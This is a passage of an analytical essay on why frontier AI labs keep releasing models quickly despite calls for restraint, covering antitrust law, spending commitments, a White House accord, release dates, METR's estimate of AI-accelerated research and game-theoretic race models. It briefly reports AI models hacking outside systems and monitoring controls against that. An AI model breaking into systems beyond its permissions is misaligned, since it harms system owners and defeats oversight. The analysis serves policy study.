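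*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, contains antitrust specialists' unattributed answers to a question about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

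Another expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all. This expert wrote that the ruling against the engineers arguably forbids it and that the agencies are not qualified to do it. If the agencies accepted safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, the expert argued, other industries would soon cite good causes of their own. The expert still wanted guidance, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

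The agencies could provide that guidance in their new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were already revising the current version, issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new version to specify when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. However, guidance wouldn't prevent subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. A statute requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the legal risk. He considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

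### How much antitrust law explains

Fear of antitrust law can discourage cooperation that is probably legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly and sharing information. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. But Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did work together on safety in 2026.

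Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a joint speed limit, but it does little to explain why any single lab moves as fast as it does. A lab that feared only the law could delay its own model, publish its reasons and let an evaluator confirm the delay. Its rivals could then decide separately whether to respond. Anthropic took the first two steps in November, when it disclosed that it had put off a training run.

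Felstead would answer that a lone pause achieves little, so the law blocks the only kind worth having, a joint one. This argument, like Anthropic's version of it, is more convincing for a long halt than for a short delay by the leading lab. The more a lab believes its rivals would respond to its example, the less it can blame the law for not slowing down first.

### Anthropic's spending commitments

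In a prospectus that leaked in late September, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The warning isn't strong evidence of sincerity, because companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. It also doesn't fit the signalling account especially well, because a prospectus is an odd place to advertise such a danger.

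The spending figures are more informative. Anthropic disclosed them in a securities filing on 2 November, shortly before its shares began trading, and they appear in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 47%, down from about 144% |
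| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | A loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before |
| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. It can meet them only if it keeps growing fast, which probably requires better models.

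Suppose, for simplicity, that the payments fall evenly over ten years. Anthropic would owe about $22.4 billion a quarter. If quarterly revenue grew by another 47%, to $25 billion, it would cover the payment with $2.6 billion to spare. If a delay kept revenue at $17 billion, Anthropic would be $5.4 billion short. The delay would cost $8 billion in lost sales and save nothing on computing, because the company has to pay for the chips whether or not it trains a new model. A company that rented computing power by the week could cut its bill while it waited.

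A short delay would cost less than in this example. Customers would keep buying the existing models, so revenue would probably still grow, and the payments may start low and rise. Chips reserved for a postponed training run could serve customers or run safety experiments. If a delay removed only a quarter of the expected growth, Anthropic would lose $2 billion and could still pay. Commitments on this scale are a strong reason to avoid a year-long halt but a much weaker reason to avoid a six-week one.

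They can also change which game the labs are playing. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab gets 3 if both labs hold back, 2 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose that restraint costs each lab 1.5 because it still has to pay for its computing power. Joint restraint is then worth only 1.5 to each lab, which is less than racing alone but still more than both racing. The labs are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and an evaluator's proof that a rival has stopped no longer gives a lab a reason to stop too.

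Anthropic chose to make these commitments, probably because it thought it would fall behind without the chips, which is the collective action problem again. It committed to many years of payments while warning that the field was moving too fast, and those payments now make it more expensive for the company to follow its own advice. Signalling theory calls this tying one's hands, and the company is now bound more tightly to growth than to any of its safety pledges.

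### OpenAI's postponed flotation

According to Basu, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising $30 billion would mean selling only about 2% of its shares, so the postponement did not leave it short of money. Staying private spared the company from quarterly reports to public shareholders, which may make an unprofitable delay easier to accept. But private investors who buy in at a $1.4 trillion valuation also expect the company to grow.

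In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that market reactions give even leaders who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive to carry on. AI shares fell in the days after the September calls. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurt the labs' business would probably hurt the whole economy. This gives the government its own reason to dislike a slowdown.

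Investors do not punish every delay, however. Anthropic's shares rose in November when it held back its next model. Investors may fear a pause by one company less than an industry-wide slowdown, which would leave expensive data centres underused. If so, labs face the least financial pressure against delays they can arrange alone, which also carry little antitrust risk.

### The White House accord

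On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for coordination between the labs, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

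Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
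3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A lab could adopt all of them and then double its speed, as long as its auditors could keep up. In the terms used at the start, the accord addresses corner-cutting but not lost time. Good audits might slow a company down in practice, but only if it waited for the results before continuing development.

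The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

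Signing the accord required little change from the companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that they had already adopted several of its practices, though the Hugging Face break-in showed that these do not always work. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could be a real improvement, so the accord may do some good even if it doesn't slow the companies down.

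Trump's opposition largely explains why there was no binding limit on pace. He rejected calls for regulation, and his administration did not want to lose its edge over China. But his opposition does not explain why the companies promised so little voluntarily. He told them to police themselves, which left them free to be strict, and any of the six could have added its own waiting period on the day it signed. A joint waiting period would have been riskier, because a voluntary accord probably gives no protection against private antitrust suits.

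The regular meetings could still be useful because they give the labs a place to hold, with the government's open approval, some of the conversations for which Amodei wanted a waiver. The legal risk is probably modest if the labs discuss only methods of testing and auditing, but it would rise if they began to discuss when to release models.

### The lead over China

Anthropic has long argued that democracies need to stay ahead in AI. In its statement on the Paris AI summit in early 2025, it listed this first among its priorities, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to "establish global military dominance". On this view, a slowdown that let China take the lead would replace one danger with another. In September, Amodei proposed letting American labs slow down together by no more than their lead over China.

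In late 2026 the best released Chinese models were some months behind the best released American ones. American labs also had stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best models may have been wider. It could close faster than past progress suggests if Chinese developers stole a leading model or learned more from American releases.

Suppose that China's best developer is eight months behind the American leader and the second American lab is two months behind. If every American lab slowed down by three months, the leader would still be five months ahead of China. If only the leader slowed down, it would fall a month behind its American rival but keep the same lead over China. Competition with China is therefore a stronger reason against a joint halt of a year than against a joint delay of three months, and it is almost no reason against Anthropic's six weeks. During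 a delay that short, the competitor that could overtake a lab is usually another American company.

Amodei has also tried to apply the argument to an international agreement. According to ABC News, he thinks democracies and authoritarian states could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with enough to deter the other.

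Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge its capabilities. Neither the United States nor China could easily tell whether the other was keeping to a speed limit on AI development, and the incident hotline between them gives them no way to check.

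Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think that the United States should stop treating AI as a race. They argue that racing brings three dangers: China might overtake the United States anyway, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, and either country might lose control of what it builds. They also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could push China into a race by announcing that it is determined to win, since China would then have little reason to hold back.

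This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country can follow closely behind without aiming for superintelligence and might change its aims once it had caught up. Still, it undermines the claim that the United States has no choice but to race.

The rivalry also gives companies that want fewer rules a convenient argument. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A company would have reason to talk this way even if China were years behind. Outsiders should therefore look at what a company gives up because of the concern, which may still be valid.

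Anthropic has turned away customers under Chinese control and supported chip controls that angered some of its suppliers. These sacrifices are better evidence of a sincere belief than a speech about national security. The chip controls also serve Anthropic's interests by holding back foreign competitors. But Amodei uses the argument about China to set a maximum length for a slowdown and then asks for one, which makes the argument less likely to be an excuse. It looks much more like an excuse when a company uses it against any delay, however short, without saying how far behind it thinks China is.

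## What the release record shows

If the warnings changed how fast companies released models, the launch dates should show some effect. The table below covers five developers from March 2023 to early December 2026. It includes each model that a developer launched as its best general-purpose model or as the start of a new generation. Each model counts once, on the day some outside users could first try it, so previews and restricted releases are included. The table excludes cheaper versions, coding-only models and updates that kept an old name.

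| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (by early Jul), GPT-6 Astra (by Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (18 Nov) |
| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr, restricted), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (Nov) |
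| Google | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 (11 Dec) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (30 Sep) |
| Meta | Llama 2 (18 Jul) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (Apr), Muse Wonder (12 Oct) |
| xAI | Grok (Nov) | Grok 1.5 (Mar), Grok 2 (Aug) | Grok 3 (Feb), Grok 4 (Jul), Grok 4.1 (Nov) | Not covered |

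Some entries are matters of judgement. GPT-4.5, for example, was OpenAI's largest model when it was released, but it was worse than o1 at hard reasoning. These choices affect the averages below. Leaving out GPT-4 Turbo would raise OpenAI's average gap for 2023 and 2024 from 183 days to 274.

### Gaps before and after the warnings

The next table gives the average number of days between consecutive flagship releases, grouped by when each gap ended, with the number of gaps in brackets. The last column starts on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

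| Developer | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to 24 February 2026 | Since 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 183 (3) | 91 (5) | 68 (5) |
| Anthropic | 116 (4) | 99 (6) | About 70 (4) |
| Google | 194 (3) | 145 (3) | 223 (1) |
| Meta | About 186 (2) | 256 (1) | About 278 (2) |
| xAI | About 142 (2) | About 154 (3) | Not covered |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released flagship models more and more often, and the trend began well before 2026. OpenAI's largest change came in 2025, when the average time between its flagship releases halved. Google, Meta and xAI have too few releases to tell whether there is a trend.

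The table doesn't allow a useful comparison of releases before and after the pause letter of March 2023, because only two of its models predate the letter, and both came out just eight days earlier.

In the year before Anthropic's change in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released five flagships, Google three and Meta one, 14 in total. At the same rate, the four companies would have released about 11 in the 284 days after the change, but they released 12. This is a rough comparison, and a difference of one could easily be chance, so the record shows no sign that the companies sped up or slowed down as a group.

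The later warnings are harder to assess. Between the employees' statement of 28 July and 5 December, the same four companies released at least five flagships. At the earlier rate, they would have released five. All four released one in the ten weeks after Amodei's essay of 12 September, with Google's coming 18 days after the essay and Meta's a month after it. These releases don't show that the companies ignored the warning, because four are far too few to show whether the pace changed, and the companies had little time to change it. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after the model's main training ended. A model that came out in October 2026 was probably almost finished when Amodei wrote, so a company that wanted to slow down straight away could have delayed the release but not avoided building the model. Any effect of Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run until January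 would appear in this record in 2027.

### Why the dates mislead

Counting only whole version numbers reverses the conclusion about Anthropic and shows its releases slowing a great deal. Claude 2 followed the first Claude by 4 months, Claude 3 took another 8, Claude 4 took more than 14 and the fifth generation took more than 12. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and then about 13 to reach GPT-6. Neither pattern is strong evidence about research, since marketing departments help decide when a model gets a new number.

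A model's place in its company's range can also mislead readers about its capability. After Anthropic made Fable its premium line, it launched Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 shared the top score on a general capability index run by the research group Epoch AI. The table includes Fable 5.1 but omits Opus 5.5, which scored higher.

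Releases also differ in how much they improve on earlier models. Google went 223 days without a new flagship and then, on 30 September, released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on the firm's own index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three releases that each added eight points over the same months would have produced about the same gain, but would count as three times as many releases. Between the two flagships, Google's cheaper Flash series, which the inclusion rule leaves out, had already reached 41 points, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

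A single launch can have several dates. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, put Argon's general availability at 13 October, five months before the early end of its own forecast. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, but Google DeepMind did not describe it as stable and generally available until that summer.

Reporting from inside Google suggests that its seven-month gap was due to internal problems rather than restraint. Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and burnt-out staff, and Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quoted an employee who said that Google had neglected coding agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. According to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis had written by August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab.

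Google's slump is a partial test of the collective action explanation, which predicts that labs will slow down when their rivals fall behind. For about seven months OpenAI and Anthropic had one fewer serious competitor, and they kept releasing flagship models about every ten weeks. But they were still close to each other, so neither had a comfortable lead. The test would have been much stronger if Google and one of the two leaders had fallen behind at the same time.

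### Models the public could not see

The largest problem with launch dates is that a company can use a model for its own research long before anyone else sees it, or without ever selling it. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of how much this matters, because METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

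This number depends heavily on the method, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It also limited the finding to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

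The speed-up is much easier to see when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an unchanged rate otherwise, which someone looking only at public models could argue for. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR's estimate is also a reason to think that Anthropic's release dates understate how much faster it was moving while its leaders called for pacing. The average gap between its flagships fell from 99 days to about 70, so it released them about 1.4 times as often. If capability was rising 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, each 70-day gap contained as much progress as 133 days used to, and each new flagship improved on the last by about a third more than before. METR's estimate and the release dates don't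 cover exactly the same periods.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn of 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI.

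If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, better methods have to contribute three units, three times as much as before, to double the total from two units to four. If methods normally contributed two units out of three, they would have to contribute five out of six, or two and a half times as much.

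Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. Tripling output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra starts with a two- to threefold increase in output, which takes four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

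That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because METR has criticised Anthropic's staff surveys. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report, and noted that people are bad at estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. The square-root formula is also a convenient assumption, and a different formula could easily give a fivefold or twentyfold speed-up.

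### Anthropic's path to its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress. The company approached that threshold more slowly in public than in private.

In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

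In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate on 5 November, and Cotra, comparing it with the policy's wording, concluded that Anthropic had probably met the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though not because of its current models.

In August, Anthropic could have published the higher figure but chose the more modest one. That counts against the simplest form of the signalling explanation, in which a company exaggerates danger to impress people. The choice was also convenient, because the policy imposes duties on a company that crosses the threshold but not on one just short of it. In September, Amodei gave the faster pace of research as his first reason for pacing, only a month after the company had described that pace in the mildest accurate terms.

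Anthropic gave the private report to METR, an outside evaluator, which might otherwise never have found the difference. No other developer appears to have allowed a comparable examination of its research speed, so the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. That evidence does not show that Anthropic was the only lab accelerating, or the one accelerating most.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

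*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google DeepMind published on the model in October, reached a very different conclusion: "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. Argon was above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

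This is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic. Google had fallen behind in coding agents, the tools most likely to speed up research, so it may have had less acceleration to measure. Automating coding also does little to speed up research overall if researchers then wait for a training run to finish or for a colleague to choose the next experiment. Still, Google assessed itself, whereas METR examined Anthropic from outside, and the two used different indexes.

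Less than two months later, at the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave another account in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in Gemini's recovery. DeepTech presented it as the main explanation.

The two accounts may describe different things. Google's development could have sped up between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu could have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help that models give their developers, which the October report also acknowledged. But the accounts differ by audience, as the signalling explanation predicts. Low acceleration in a safety report implies lower risk and less need for new safeguards, while talk of recursive self-improvement in an interview about a comeback makes the company sound formidable. Republishing the October index with two more months of data would show whether the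 pace had changed.

### Restricted releases

The record contains restraint as well as speed, and most of it dates from 2026.

| Release | What the developer held back | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | Its hacking ability |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Access for outside software developers at launch | That channel needed different safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Help with certain topics | Misuse, for instance in cyberattacks |
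| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | General access at first | More testing, and reportedly a government request |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Access beyond approved partners | The safeguards on Fable 5.1, its public counterpart, were the route to general use |

Developers did not give the race as the main reason for any of these restrictions, though they had in earlier cases, when Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and OpenAI spent months on GPT-4. By 2026, when many more people were warning about racing, companies held models back because of specific dangers they could describe and test for. Even Anthropic's delay to its next training run, which Amodei disclosed in an essay about pacing, was mainly for security and alignment.

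A specific danger is easier to act on than the risk of racing. A company can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, add a filter and measure again, but there is no agreed test for how much a release will speed up rivals. A delay over a specific danger also has a natural end point, while a delay over racing has no obvious one. Quartz (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.5 to developers once it had suitable safeguards.

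According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with added filters against misuse. It also won't answer questions about distillation, and it gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is a cheap way for a competitor to catch up. These limits make Fable 5 less useful for building a rival model. They might slow the field a little, but they don't restrict how Anthropic uses the unfiltered model in its own research.

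The same is true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic made a sacrifice by holding it back, which kept a dangerous tool from criminals for some months. This also widened the gap between what Anthropic had and what everybody else could use. A restricted release is close to the right response if the main worry is hackers, but it does little about the risk of a lab using AI to build more advanced AI. If that is the main worry, a table of public releases will make the company look more cautious than it is.

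Google gave Argon to selected users for 13 days before general release, and its report describes a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. But companies also use previews for commercial reasons, such as finding bugs and rationing scarce chips, so a preview alone is weak evidence of care.

### Late and missing safety documents

The clearest signs of haste come from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and within a week anyone could use the model for free. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the model had gone through safety testing, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April it published a short card that critics found thin.

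OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model." According to AI News Today, the model was in ChatGPT a month later. OpenAI then said that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, which did have a system card, and opened a web page with safety test results for its models.

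OpenAI has a better defence than Google. The White House commitments of 2023 covered models more powerful than the existing frontier, and GPT-4.1 was not one. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings when it came out, so it was the kind of model the commitments covered. Google called it experimental, but that made little difference to users, who could do the same things with it in March as in June. If the label were enough, a company could put off its safety documents for as long as it liked by not declaring a model finished.

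xAI was slower than Google. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised it in public. Musk had founded xAI as the careful alternative to such companies.

A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Stronger evidence came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. That could be true for simple tests, such as whether a model refuses a forbidden request, but automation helps less when testers have to find dangers nobody has thought to look for.

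The documents have since improved. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described work with outside testers and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. Google's report on Argon is more than 90 pages long, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is far longer. Public criticism probably helped, and so did a California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a safety report no later than the launch of a new frontier model. Complying had no visible effect on the companies' launch schedules, which suggests that publishing documents late had saved them very little time in 2025.

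## What game-theoretic models say about informed racing

Release dates don't show how the labs would have acted with fewer rivals, a smaller prize or a clearer view of each other's work. In a formal model, an economist can change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. The developers in the models below all know that racing can end in a disaster that would hurt them too, but under some conditions they race anyway. Whether they stop depends mostly on what each expects its rivals to do if it holds back.

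### Less care for a better chance of winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0.

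A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its care *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Having more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) reduces care. A wider spread of capability (μ) increases it, because a small cut is then less likely to change who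 wins.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's level of care depends on the size of its lead, Δ. Let *s* be the leader's care, measured as its chance of avoiding disaster, and let *e* be enmity, the share of the payoff a team loses if a rival wins. The runner-up could win by taking Δ less care than the leader, for an expected payoff of *s* − Δ, or let the leader win, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). It stops competing once the leader has reduced its care to Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

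The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model because teams can use it to decide when to gamble on safety. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut them until the rival gives up. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, chooses its precautions for the average case. However, public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability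 matters a lot, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

The information in this model concerns how capable the rivals are. Each team chooses its level of care only once, so no team can see a rival being careful and respond in kind. Labs' ability to pace themselves depends on that kind of response, so the result isn't a strong argument against letting outsiders report on what labs are doing.

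### Keeping level with safety

Within weeks of Amodei's September essay, economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia modeled such a race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed *g*. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

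Five numbers determine what the firms do. The values here make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

- *g* = 0.5, the speed at which safety advances. Racing is twice as fast.
- α = 2, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β = 1, the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
- *r* = 3, the rate at which firms discount future profit.
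- λ, the hazard rate, or the rate at which disaster strikes while the leading firm is above the threshold. In the full model it can rise with the distance above the threshold, but here it stays constant.

In this case, both firms start exactly on the threshold. A profit stream that grows at a steady rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today per unit of current profit. If both firms pace, meaning they advance at the same speed as the threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no danger, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at α − β = 1, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ), or 1/(2 + λ).

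| Hazard rate λ | If both pace | If both race | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.3125 | Pacing only |

The outcome changes at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.0. Firms that pace together give up (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 of growth, so pacing is worth more to them than joint racing only if the hazard it avoids exceeds 0.5. Below that level pacing cannot last, because either firm can race and get at least the joint-racing value whatever its rival does.

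A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Suppose it is slightly ahead and its rival will always race. If the leader races, its profit grows at α − β = 1. If it paces on the threshold, its own progress adds *g*α = 1 to growth and its rival's progress subtracts β = 1, so its profit doesn't grow. Slowing down alone therefore lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α = 1.0. Above a hazard of 1.0, even a leader whose rival always races prefers to hold back for a while, so always racing no longer makes sense.

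When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms are in a situation much like the assurance game described at the start. Both would prefer a payoff of 0.400 to 0.345, but neither can get it by slowing down alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with the same effective hazard of 0.9, a leader tries. It paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and races too. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. The failed attempt lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, so a fairly small reward for going first would make the attempt worthwhile in this example.

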